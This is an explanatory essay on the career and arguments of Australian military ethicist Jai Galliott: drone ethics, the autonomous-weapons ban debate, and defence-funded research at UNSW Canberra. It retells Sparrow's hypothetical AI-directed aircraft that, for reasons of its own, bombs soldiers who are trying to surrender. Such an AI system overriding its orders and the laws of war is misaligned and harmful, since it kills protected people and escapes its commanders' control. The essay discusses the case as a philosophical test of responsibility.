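# The career and work of Jai Galliott, Australian military ethicist

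## How did a naval officer become a philosopher of military robots?

Jai Galliott is an Australian philosopher who works on the ethics of military technology, especially robots and weapons that operate with little or no human control. He served briefly as an officer of the Royal Australian Navy, wrote a doctorate on military robots at Macquarie University in Sydney, and later led the Values in Defence and Security Technology Group at UNSW Canberra. He is of interest mainly because he has taken both sides in the dispute over autonomous weapons. He supported the international campaign to ban them until 2015, when, according to Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, he had a "radical change in opinion". Since then he has argued for regulating them instead. His doctoral work dates from just before that change and contains material that either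 side could use.

An unmanned system is a military vehicle or weapon with no person aboard. A crew may steer it remotely, as with the armed Predator drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan, or it may partly direct itself. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This is close to the United States' definition, which Galliott and Forge cite in a later exchange about the ethics of weapons design. The difference matters here because much of Galliott's early writing is about remotely steered drones, while the campaign for a ban is about autonomous weapons.

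Just war theory is a set of moral principles on when a state may start a war, how it may fight and how it should end the war. On the usual list, a state may go to war only for a just cause, with the right intention, under a proper authority, with a reasonable chance of success, as a last resort, and if the expected good outweighs the expected harm. Once at war, it may attack only military targets, and the harm of each attack must not outweigh the good. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians, the wounded and those who surrender. *Ethique et diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2022) describes it as the legal translation of just war theory's rules on how to fight.

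### From the navy to Macquarie and UNSW

Little public information is available about Galliott's naval service. The author note to his *Unmanned Weapons* (2013), a 68-page booklet, says that he "served briefly as an officer of the Royal Australian Navy" before entering academia. The note to *Military Robots* (2015) repeats this almost word for word. An early profile at the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), which he seems to have written himself in a joking third person, mentions "a brief stint in the military", after which he "started a crazy thing called a PhD". The Modern War Institute at West Point, the United States Army's academy, lists him simply as a former naval officer. None of these sources gives a rank, a specialism or a date, and all read as if Galliott supplied the text. They support little more than a short period of service followed by a doctorate. They also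 don't connect his service with unmanned systems, so it is unsafe to assume that he came to the subject through handling them.

His academic path is easier to date, though the notes leave out what he studied before the doctorate. By August 2013 he was a philosopher at Macquarie, according to the booklet's author note. The SSIT profile says he taught undergraduate and master's courses ranging from practical ethics and bioethics to violence in world politics. It does not name his post, and he may well have been a doctoral candidate who taught. The 2013 note also lists his book as "Unmanned Systems: Mapping the Moral Landscape", evidently a working title for the book published two years later.

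He was already publishing by then. In March 2012 the *Journal of Military Ethics* published his reply to Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher who had argued that there is a moral duty to use drones. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications, lists his second contribution to the same dispute later that year and his 2013 review of *Killing by Remote Control*, a collection on drone ethics that Strawser edited.

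For his doctorate, Galliott wrote *Military robots* (2014), a 246-page thesis by publication. Mianna Lotz was the principal supervisor and Aleksandar Pavkovic the additional one. Ashgate published the book in 2015 under the same title. The two are the same work for most purposes, since the book's ten chapters follow those of the thesis in the same order, and the abstract in Macquarie's repository refers to the thesis as "this book".

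Galliott moved to the University of New South Wales (UNSW) at about the same time. A 2015 book chapter still lists his affiliation as Macquarie, while the author note to *Military Robots* lists him as a research fellow at UNSW. Tim McFarland, then a doctoral candidate at Melbourne Law School, reviewed the book in 2017 and described Galliott more specifically as a postdoctoral research fellow in "Indo-Pacific Defense".

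The book got a fair amount of attention for a first monograph. Frost's *Book Review* (2015) appeared in the journal of RUSI, a London defence institute, and Drone Wars' *Book Review* welcomed the book as one of very few on its subject. The publisher's page quotes warmer praise, including a line from *International Affairs* about "a brilliant applied ethicist", but the publisher chose these extracts. One extract, written by McFarland, appears there twice, credited once to an engineering magazine and once to an online repository of papers.

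### A duty to use robots, and reasons to hold back

Galliott begins the moral argument with a contract between citizens and the state. As McFarland describes it, citizens entrust their security to the state because it is best able to protect them, and in return the state claims a monopoly on armed violence. The state delegates most of this work to its military, which then owes citizens protection that is as effective and efficient as possible, in terms of both lives and money. If an unmanned system protects them better, or equally well with fewer lives lost or less money spent, the state and its forces are obliged to use it.

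This is a stronger claim than permission, and it resembles Strawser's. Strawser argued from a principle of "unnecessary risk", which holds that it is wrong to send a person into danger to do a job that a drone can do without any loss of capability. In a review of *Military Robots* (2017), Shrivastav notes that Galliott combines this principle with the social contract of Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau. Strawser's principle mainly gives grounds for complaint to soldiers whose commanders expose them to danger for no good reason. Galliott's contract gives citizens grounds for complaint as well. It also makes the duty conditional, since it does not support a weapon that leaves citizens no safer, however many pilots the weapon keeps out of danger.

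McFarland's main complaint is about this foundation. He points out that philosophers have long criticised social contract theory, and that several have questioned whether it describes the experience and obligations of all citizens. More recent writers doubt that the state is still the sole protector of its people or the only holder of armed force. Galliott defends just war theory against its critics before relying on it, but he does not do the same for social contract theory, so McFarland wonders how much of the duty still holds.

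Much of the argument probably still holds if the state is only the main protector of its citizens, because it still owes them competent protection. The more awkward problem is that a contract between a state and its own citizens does not account for the interests of the people under the drones. Galliott relies on just war theory to do that.

His central worry there is that when a state takes its own soldiers off the battlefield, it shifts some of the danger to enemy combatants, which may be acceptable, and some to civilians, which Galliott finds more troubling. This happens partly for political reasons. When none of its own soldiers die, the public has less reason to object to a war, and leaders find it easier to start one, especially with euphemism and careful handling of the media. The causes are also psychological, because an operator who kills through a screen may become morally disengaged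 and take less care over who is a legitimate target and how much force is proportionate. Galliott also thinks that being at war during a shift and at home after it can harm operators and lead to serious breaches of the rules. From an earlier chapter, Shrivastav adds the dangers of complacency about drones and dependency on them, and the technical limits of using them in cities.

Machines do not become callous, and Galliott grants that more automation could relieve some of these concerns. But he makes a strong case for keeping people in the decision chain, even where commanders must trade off some fighting capability against limiting harm to civilians.

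Galliott had worked longest on the asymmetry objection, which holds that a war in which only one side can really be hurt crosses a moral line. Strawser had dismissed it by drawing on the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who denies that soldiers on the two sides of a war are moral equals. Strawser reasoned that nobody owes a fair fight to an enemy fighting for an unjust cause. In *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, Galliott (2012) replied that the moral equality of combatants is harder to overturn than Strawser supposed. He argued that past a certain level of asymmetry, the justification for war may lapse, and "some sort of policing action may remain the only option". This matters because police may ordinarily kill only to stop an immediate threat, whereas soldiers may kill enemy soldiers more or less on sight.

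The argument is good for the extreme case but hard to apply to lesser ones. Most states that fly drones also have troops, bases and cities that an enemy can reach, and "a certain level" is too vague to guide a government. Still, the argument shows that Galliott was not simply an enthusiast for the technology. A later philosopher, Hall, places him among the "more centrist" critics of drone warfare, who object that it breaches proportionality and want, among other things, heavier regulation.

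His third source of restraint is the end of the war, which had received far less attention in just war theory than the other two. Galliott holds that a just war aims to vindicate a society's fundamental rights, so a victorious state needs what he calls a "comprehensive ethical exit strategy". He tests drones against the philosopher Brian Orend's ten-point plan for ending wars justly and finds that they hinder much of it. People who live under drones and see the strikes as inaccurate and excessive become afraid to gather, which makes it harder to rebuild civil society or to disarm it. The strikes may also radicalise so many people that they "create more terrorists than the number of enemy combatants they kill". That is an empirical claim, and McFarland reports it only as a possibility that Galliott raises. If it is true, it also bears on the contract, because a campaign that produces more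 enemies than it removes is not protecting the citizens who paid for it. Galliott offers remedies, such as using unmanned systems for open communication and for direct support to relief work.

Together, the duty and the restraints explain his conclusion in the thesis abstract that robotic systems may need to play "a much more limited combat role than ..." if states are to meet their moral and strategic objectives. This is more cautious than his later reputation would suggest. He thought the contract supported the machines only up to the point where the risk fell on the wrong people.

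Shrivastav objects that Galliott covers the philosophy but not the law. He finds no discussion of international humanitarian law, the United Nations convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, or Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check the legality of new weapons. He also thinks the examples are too American. The legal objection is more serious, because a government that fully accepted Galliott's argument would still need some procedure for deciding which weapons to field.

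### Who is to blame when the machine decides?

The last substantive chapter of *Military Robots* addresses the responsibility gap, the claim that nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm that a sufficiently autonomous weapon causes. Shrivastav traces the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, developed its best-known military version, which Galliott set out to refute.

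In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, for reasons of its own, and not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten the onlookers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it, because killing people with nobody answerable treats them "like vermin". He therefore asks who would be responsible for the bombing.

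Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers, which is fair if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer took on the risk. A system that learns from experience will also make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their grown children do.

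Armed forces prefer to blame the commanding officer, and Sparrow concedes that this works for ordinary weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss and is responsible for them. The same rule would cover autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable, but they are valued because they choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it, and the more the choice is the machine's own, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the result.

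The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that to hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. Its suffering would have to move us to pity, and we would have to owe it compensation if we punished it by mistake. No existing weapon comes close to meeting these conditions. A machine that did would be a moral person, and we would have to mourn its destruction as we mourn a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

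Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to take the blame. He does not think that requiring human approval for each attack will solve the problem for long, because combat is getting faster than human reactions and enemies will attack the communication links that approval depends on. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

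Galliott accepts a fair amount of this. *Responsibility and War Machines* (2015), his chapter on the same problem, starts from conditions for moral responsibility drawn from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. A responsible agent makes a free and intentional causal contribution to an act, knows the relevant facts, and could have done otherwise. Military technology makes these conditions harder to meet by distancing users from what they do and obscuring the chain of causes, but he denies that it makes them impossible to meet. He reads just war theory as never having required a single guilty individual, so several people can share responsibility, and so can institutions. Responsibility can also be forward-looking, so Galliott asks who was in a position to foresee and prevent such deaths, rather than whom to punish for them, as Sparrow does.

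In the case of Sparrow's aircraft, this moves the inquiry to the months before take-off. Engineers built a machine that could form its own reasons for killing prisoners, somebody tested it, an institution accepted it into service, and an officer launched it. Galliott insists that we must never lose sight of the human role in "engineering and unleashing" these systems.

Sparrow could make the obvious reply that this doesn't close the gap. Suppose everybody took every reasonable precaution and the aircraft bombed the column anyway. Then nobody failed in a forward-looking duty, and there is still no one to answer for the dead. The best response on Galliott's behalf is that if the people involved knew the aircraft might act on reasons of its own, they did not take every reasonable precaution, because launching it was already a failure of care. Filler (2026) makes nearly the same argument in *Responsibility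 in Machine Age Warfare*, holding that the law requires commanders to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well and that those who authorise one they cannot reliably understand remain culpable.

But this response preserves responsibility only by forbidding the kind of machine Sparrow described and limiting weapons to those whose behaviour people can predict. On that reading, the two philosophers disagree less about the aircraft than about whether real autonomous weapons will be much like it.

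Galliott made his position unnecessarily hard to defend by writing that responsibility should fall on the "agents of war, whether human, machine, or some combination thereof". McFarland calls this possibly contentious and says that the notion of placing ethical responsibility on a machine "must be explained". Sparrow directs his argument about punishment at this idea, and spreading responsibility over a group does not help if one member cannot bear any. The theory was also unfinished, since according to Shrivastav the chapter only lays foundations and leaves the precise implications to further work. Galliott's position would be stronger if it assigned responsibility only to engineers, institutions and commanders.

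Philosophers still disagree about the responsibility gap. In a survey of the debate, Oimann (2023) divides them into those who think the gap can be closed and those who think it cannot. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI creates no such gap. Sparrow later emphasized a different objection, that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replied that autonomous weapons are no different from widely accepted weapons in this way.

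For Galliott, if people can still answer for what autonomous weapons do, one of the main reasons for prohibiting them no longer holds. He therefore suggested in the 2015 chapter that "more moderate regulation will perhaps prove more important than an outright ban".

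## Why did he turn against a ban on autonomous weapons?

Galliott stated his preference for regulation cautiously in the 2015 chapter, but much more bluntly that July in reply to an open letter.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh released the letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people among the early signatories. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), the coalition of human rights groups that had been pressing for a ban, listed Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as signatories. Walsh was a professor at UNSW, Galliott's own university.

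The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", such as armed quadcopters that find and kill people who meet certain criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines saves lives on the owner's side but makes it easier to go to war, which was also Galliott's worry in *Military Robots*, but they were more concerned about an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power built them they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and would soon reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories also feared a public backlash against AI research in general. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond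 meaningful human control".

Two days later Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". He wrote that his own work had fuelled the "scare campaign" he now opposed. Early in the debate, he said, he was among hundreds of people who supported the Campaign and one of its member groups, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He did not say when this was or mention any event that changed his mind. He said only that he "came to realise" four things. At least one of them, the human role behind every machine, also appears in his chapter on responsibility. The essay is therefore weaker evidence of why he changed his mind than of why he opposed a ban.

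### Galliott's four arguments and Walsh's replies

Walsh (2015), in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, answered the essay point by point on 14 August.

Galliott began by claiming that no robot can really kill without human intervention. He granted that nobody may need to oversee a weapon while it is in use, but he thought it preposterous to overlook the programmers, cognitive scientists and engineers who built it, and the commander, military force and government that decided to use it. Walsh called Galliott's claim false, citing the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Walsh wrote that in automatic mode it can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they unambiguously raise their hands in surrender.

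Walsh used "intervention" to mean that a person acts at the moment of the attack, which is the sense in the letter's definition, and Galliott had already granted that a weapon can attack without this. Galliott meant that people design and deploy the weapon, which is true of every weapon. It is true of landmines, and most states have banned those. His point helps against the responsibility gap, but it doesn't show that those people control whom the weapon kills, and the signatories were worried about control.

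His argument about ships' guns was stronger. The Australian navy has for years used close-in weapon systems, which are computer-controlled guns that fire thousands of rounds a minute as a ship's last defence against missiles. In autonomous mode the gun searches for targets, assesses the threat, aims and fires, so it fits the letter's definition. Galliott argued that nobody objects to these guns because navies use them far out at sea, against objects approaching the ship fast, where the risk of killing a civilian is "virtually nil". He thought governments should concentrate on existing laws that confine such weapons to narrow circumstances, though he didn't say which laws.

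Walsh replied that this missed the point, because the gun is defensive and the letter called for a ban only on offensive weapons. The letter's last sentence does specify offensive weapons, but its definition of autonomous weapons does not include the word "offensive". An article launching the letter in The Conversation (2015) had also said that armed forces could keep using any defensive technology they liked.

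But it is hard to sort weapons by whether they are defensive. Most people would also call a sentry robot that guards a border defensive, so the ban Walsh wanted might not cover his own example of a machine that kills without intervention. Galliott considered where a weapon operates and whom it might hit, which separates the ship's gun from the sentry much better. The gun fires at missiles over open water, while the sentry fires at people, some of whom may be civilians. I think this is the best argument in the essay, but it supports limits on places and targets, which a treaty could include.

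Galliott's claim about thinking machines is much weaker. He wrote that many signatories were really worried about sentient robots, not weapons that select their own targets. He found it understandable that people expect truly intelligent machines, since powered flight led to space flight in less than 70 years, but he held that such machines will never exist. He suggested as explanations that humans have a soul no machine can replicate, or that some processes in the brain are not computations. But a quadcopter doesn't need to be sentient to hunt people who fit a description. Walsh correctly answered that the letter does not discuss sentience, and he added that even "stupid AI" would be very bad in a swarm of armed quadcopters.

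Galliott also grouped Sparrow's problem with sentience, suggesting that a robot "too autonomous to hold a human responsible" will never exist either. But the learning machines that worried Sparrow need not be conscious, so the problem remains even if Galliott was right about consciousness.

Finally, Galliott argued that UN bans are "virtually useless" because the "bad guys" ignore them, and told readers to ask anyone who had lost a leg to a recently laid landmine. Walsh disagreed. He counted the bans on biological weapons, space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers as great successes, and noted that China and the United States had already developed blinding lasers before the 1998 ban. Some states have broken or never joined the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but he argued that stigma has limited the use of these weapons. By his figures, states had destroyed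 46 million landmines since the Ottawa Treaty prohibited them.

Landmines give each of them some support. In a working paper for a UN weapons meeting, Australia (2025) counted at least 60 states with anti-personnel mines still in the ground in 2024, but reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty. A ban can save many people even if it doesn't stop everyone. Galliott's argument also counts against his own proposal, since groups that ignore a ban will hardly obey the "more effective and practical regulation" that he wanted in its place.

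Galliott could have made a stronger version of this argument. Bans probably hold best for weapons that armies can easily do without, and autonomous weapons may be too useful for that. The signatories said the weapons would be cheap and need no rare materials, so inspectors would also struggle to find them. These problems make blinding lasers a less encouraging precedent than Walsh suggested, though they don't make a ban worthless.

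Walsh thought the essay's central weakness was that it neither answered the signatories' main argument, that an arms race would end in disaster, nor said where the development Galliott welcomed would lead. That complaint seems fair, and none of Galliott's four arguments answers it, even on a generous reading. Walsh was less careful when he listed supporters of a ban. He included the US Department of Defense "for the time being", but at the Geneva talks a year later the American delegation only restated its commitment to existing law.

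Despite its title, the essay also gives almost no reason to welcome the weapons. Other critics of the letter did offer one. The journalist Evan Ackerman, whom Gizmodo quoted to disagree with him, asked whether armed robots could do better than armed humans and so reduce casualties on both sides. *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (2015), which appeared four days after Galliott's essay, called for experiments before policy decisions. Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, also preferred regulation to a ban in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* He wanted serious investment in arms control at home and internationally, which partly answers the worry about an arms race.

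### The Geneva talks and the cost of a ban

Galliott supplied some of the missing argument in a 2016 opinion piece for the *Sydney Morning Herald*, which UNSW republished. Diplomats had met in Geneva for a third round of informal talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. He reported that the delegates had made little progress even in defining an autonomous weapon. Some delegations, many from poorer countries, held that letting machines make life and death decisions would breach international humanitarian law. Others stressed that no such weapons existed and said their governments did not intend to develop any. Australia, Canada and the United States reaffirmed their commitment to reviewing new weapons under Article 36.

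Article 36, which dates from 1977, requires a state reviewing a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. So a gun that cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer might pass a review for use on the open sea but fail one for use in a town. This fits Galliott's argument about ships' guns. Shrivastav found this kind of review missing from *Military Robots*.

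The weakness of relying on weapons reviews is that each state reviews its own weapons, and no outside body checks the result. Reviews also assess weapons one at a time, so they can't do much about an arms race, which could continue even if every new weapon passed.

Campaigners for a ban rely more on meaningful human control, the standard that people must keep real control over the use of lethal force. People disagree about what counts as real control. A strict reading requires a person to approve each attack, while a looser one requires only that a commander understand the weapon and limit where, when and at what it can fire.

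Galliott's reading was looser still. He wrote that humans remain in meaningful control "even if they are not present at the moment lethal action is executed", because people program, build and maintain the machine and because it will never have consciousness. If that is enough, no weapon could fail the test, so it can't separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. He would have done better to defend the commander's limits on place and target. He came close at the end of the piece, where he suggested the weapons would be most valuable in "controlled environments away from civilians".

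He feared that governments would decide that doing something was better than doing nothing, "possibly to the detriment of advanced states". He thought new international rules could hold back weapons that promised to spare troops physical and psychological injury, work more effectively and efficiently in battle, and limit war's damage. He also thought arguments over definitions could distract governments from regulating at home. He blamed the Campaign for using alarmist language and then hedging its claims once the UN had taken up the issue. He also blamed the UN for letting the Campaign's members dominate earlier discussions, so that humanitarian concerns took priority over the question of how to balance them with security.

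Galliott called bans useless but also feared the harm a ban would do. He probably meant that law-abiding states would obey a ban while others ignored it. Otherwise the two claims conflict, because a useless ban would hold nothing back. His 2016 piece, which treats fewer injured troops simply as a benefit, is harder to reconcile with his warnings in *Military Robots* about what follows when a state's own soldiers are out of danger.

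Galliott predicted that states and armed groups would break a ban, but ten years later there is still no ban to test this. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Reuters reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Australia told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It supports the Geneva talks, however, and in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal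 Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) it joined 20 other states in warning that a process outside them would be a step backwards. This record doesn't show that bans are futile, but it suggests that some of the countries best able to build these weapons would stay out of a treaty. That gives Galliott's pessimism some support, although the landmine ban has done some good without every state.

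## What did he do at UNSW Canberra, and what is his role now?

Instead of seeking a ban, Galliott worked with the people who design and use the weapons. He did much of this through the Values in Defence and Security Technology Group (VDST Group), which he led at UNSW Canberra, the university's campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Future officers of all three services study there, so the group could survey trainees as well as advise engineers.

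The group existed by 2018–19, when the Modern War Institute described Galliott as its leader, but its founding date is unclear. It belonged to the School of Engineering and Information Technology, an unusual place for a philosopher to work. Austin Wyatt, a research associate in the group, studied how autonomous weapons might disrupt South-East Asia. The philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio was also a member by 2021. Bianca Baggiarini, a political sociologist, worked on the group's survey of trainee officers. She was a postdoctoral researcher at UNSW Canberra, according to a profile at The Conversation, but may not have been a formal member of the group.

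The group sold a service called value-sensitive design. Its brochure, UNSW's *Value-Sensitive Design*, starts from the idea that every design reflects ethical, legal and social values, which usually go unstated. Engineers who build a warning system, for example, must decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one threat, and may not notice that this is partly a moral decision. The group offered to identify these values and build them into robots, AI, cyber systems and human enhancement (technology that improves soldiers' physical or mental abilities). A second brochure, UNSW's *Value-Sensitive Design of Trusted Systems*, advertises a team of ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, cognitive scientists and engineers, many with security clearances. Neither brochure explains the steps of the method or gives evidence for the claim that it is "proven to yield better design outcomes".

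The group also left unclear whose values it meant. It promised to insert "specific organisational values" into military products, and its partners included the Australian and American defence departments. It also promised to respect society's values, but listed that benefit alongside "limiting negative PR". A weapon can be wrong to use even if it pleases its users and gets good press. A method that aims at acceptance therefore needs some independent check on the values it builds in, and the brochures don't describe one.

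### How much authority will soldiers hand over?

One of the group's main projects was a $1 million study for the US Department of Defense on soldiers' tolerance for autonomous systems. The sum was most likely in Australian dollars. The Modern War Institute gives no currency, but UNSW's *Shaping technology around the human experience*, which appears to list the same project, gives "A$1 million". The money probably came from an award by the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Initiative, the Pentagon's social science programme. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) acknowledge that award in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* but don't state its value.

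In *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, Galliott (2018) argued that engineering is only part of the problem in the relationship between soldiers and robots. Military leaders usually treat that relationship as a matter of trust, which engineers can mostly provide. Cappuccio and colleagues later distinguished trust from acceptance and tolerance. Trust is the expectation that a robot will do its job competently, and acceptance is how likeable and credible people find it as a companion or co-worker. Tolerance is how easily people give it authority and responsibility for decisions that only humans used to make. A soldier might trust a drone to hit what it aims at and still object to letting it choose the target. *Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance*, a paper on how to measure these attitudes, describes tolerance as resilience to an uncanny sense of isolation and displacement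 that people can feel around autonomous machines.

The concept is useful because making a drone more accurate would not satisfy a soldier who objects to it choosing targets. But it isn't obvious that armed forces should want more tolerance. A soldier may score low because of unfamiliarity or because they soundly judge that a person should make the decision, and the score alone does not show which.

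Cappuccio and colleagues gave the wary soldier some support in 2021. They wrote that autonomous machines could not reliably make sense of context or interpret human priorities, so they could work without supervision only in tightly controlled settings, which exist "virtually never on a battlefield". Their main subject is anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as if they had intentions and feelings. A pilot flying beside an autonomous jet must anticipate its next move quickly, and reading goals into its behaviour may be the fastest way to do so. They think armed forces can't suppress this habit and should design machines and train troops with it in mind, while watching for the dangerous misunderstandings it can cause. They compare theories in the paper and leave testing to later work.

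### The A$9 million study

The larger project began in 2019. University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) announced it as a five-year, A$9 million study led jointly by Galliott and Rain Liivoja, an associate professor in the university's law school. The funding came through the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems, a A$50 million initiative the federal government launched in 2017. Computerworld reported that the two universities contributed A$3.5 million between them.

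Liivoja wanted to clarify the legal and ethical limits on autonomous systems and to find out where autonomy could help armed forces obey the law. Liivoja suggested that machines may be more reliable than people in some high-risk situations and so save lives. Galliott put more weight on the users, saying that trust between people and machines was almost impossible without first understanding the users' values.

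He planned to survey defence personnel about what they expected from robots, and to pair ethicists and lawyers with programmers and engineers while a weapon was still being designed. Computerworld illustrated the approach with a tank whose computer vision identifies a "person with weapon" and aims a gun at them. The screen could show the computer's confidence as a percentage, or draw a green box around the person. A box shows no uncertainty, so it may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests. A percentage shows that the computer could be wrong, but a hurried gunner may read 85% as a yes, and the number means little to someone who doesn't know how often the system is right when it shows 85%. Neither display helps with the legal question of whether an armed person is a combatant, since farmers and police officers carry guns too.

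Whoever designs the screen therefore influences who gets shot, even if a soldier fires the gun. Galliott accepted this and said that the programmer would have "a degree of responsibility" for how the machine used force, a practical example of the shared responsibility he had defended in 2015. He was less convincing about the soldier. He told Computerworld that the human involved would be "very distant from any effect" but would remain "the ultimate moral and legal arbiter". A distant commander can answer for an attack in court, but needs time and good information to judge it beforehand, and an autonomous system may not provide either.

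The plans also included an advisory board that organisations could consult about ethics, and research on software that would recognise ambulances and hospitals and alert soldiers to them. The software idea is similar to Galliott and Jason Scholz's proposal for weapons that abort attacks on protected people and sites.

The study ran from January 2019 to June 2024, according to the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*. No final report appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the advisory board ever met or whether the research changed any weapon. Some of the results may be confidential, as defence work often is, but without them outsiders can't judge what the A$9 million achieved.

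### What the trainee officers thought

The best-documented work from these years is the VDST Group's early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) said they believed it was the largest survey of serving military personnel on the subject. They don't name its funder, so it could have been part of either the American project or the Australian one.

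The trainees considered four increasingly independent robots and rated their willingness to deploy with each on a combat mission. Only 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to serve with a robot that a human fully controlled, and 6% with one that performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. Willingness fell sharply for the third robot, which could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas, though 51.7% were still at least somewhat willing to deploy with it. Opposition was highest to the fourth robot, which fits the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon.

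Galliott and Wyatt concluded that "a significant majority" of trainees would be unwilling to deploy with such a weapon, and The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* repeated the claim. The breakdown by service doesn't support it, because 41.9% of navy trainees, 48.2% of army trainees and 50% of air force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, or about 47% overall. They form a majority only if one adds the trainees who were unsure, as the article does in a note about the third robot. Still, 47% is a lot among people who have chosen a military career.

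Between 83% and 89% of the trainees thought it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12% thought the same about enemy combatants, which Galliott and Wyatt took as a warning sign that more ethics training was needed. Among the risks, more than 86% rated accuracy as important, 83% safety, 75.5% loss of human control and 59.4% accountability. The trainees were apparently less worried about the responsibility gap, a longstanding concern of Galliott and Sparrow, than about a weapon hitting the wrong target.

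Galliott and Wyatt recommended that officers get used to autonomous systems through training, war games and exercises. This makes sense where the unease comes from unfamiliarity, and some trainees did object to descriptions that would also fit equipment already in service, such as remotely operated gun turrets. But the recommendation is odd for a group that promised to start from users' values. If nearly half of future officers don't want to serve with a machine that kills on its own, that is at least as good a reason to change the machine as to retrain the officers.

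Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka are more guarded in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*. They found the academy's cadets open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions", but warned against "unchecked technological fetishism". They also worried about moral deskilling, in which people get worse at moral judgement because they leave it to machines.

### The dispute with his former allies

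Galliott's old colleagues in the campaign for a ban had objected to the A$9 million study as soon as the universities announced it. Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Computerworld that the group was "shocked". She took the funding to mean that the government thought engineers could program ethics and the laws of war into machines. She said that many AI experts believed this would never be possible, and that the research was therefore "doomed".

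This is a good objection to a machine that is supposed to make moral judgements, but much of the planned work didn't need such a machine. Software can learn to recognise a red cross on a roof without understanding why hospitals matter, and people, not the software, choose between a green box and a percentage. Still, the VDST Group invited the criticism by advertising a programme for "embedding ethics and law into the design of future autonomous weapons".

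Toby Walsh, who had replied to Galliott's 2015 essay, was "severely disappointed" that their university was spending so much on this side of the problem. He warned that autonomous weapons would obey any order, including one to kill all children, and that they would reach the black market once built. A safeguard in an Australian weapon may prevent accidents, but it won't protect anyone from a copy whose owner has removed it.

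Galliott replied that there was no point in pushing for a ban that was "never going to occur". He said working directly with developers would "drive a better humanitarian outcome" than being "a constant contrarian". So far he has been right that there would be no treaty. There is no public evidence of what developers changed on the researchers' advice, so it is unclear whether he did more good by working with them. He could also have done both, since a researcher can advise on the weapons armies are building now and still support a treaty to limit later ones.

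He was also unfair to his critics, describing the backlash as coming from "a very small subset of people who are absolute pacifist peaceniks". In an Ipsos poll that Computerworld cited, 59% of Australians opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 15% supported it. Most of those opposed had probably never heard of his study, but few can have been absolute pacifists.

### Fellowships and present role

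Galliott continued to receive defence funding after the 2019 study began. GrantConnect, the Australian government's register of grants, lists an award to him at UNSW under the Defence Department's 2020 strategic policy programme. The award funded research on cultural attitudes to teams of humans and machines in the Indo-Pacific. UNSW (2023) invited papers for a conference on much the same subject, and the conference may have grown out of the grant.

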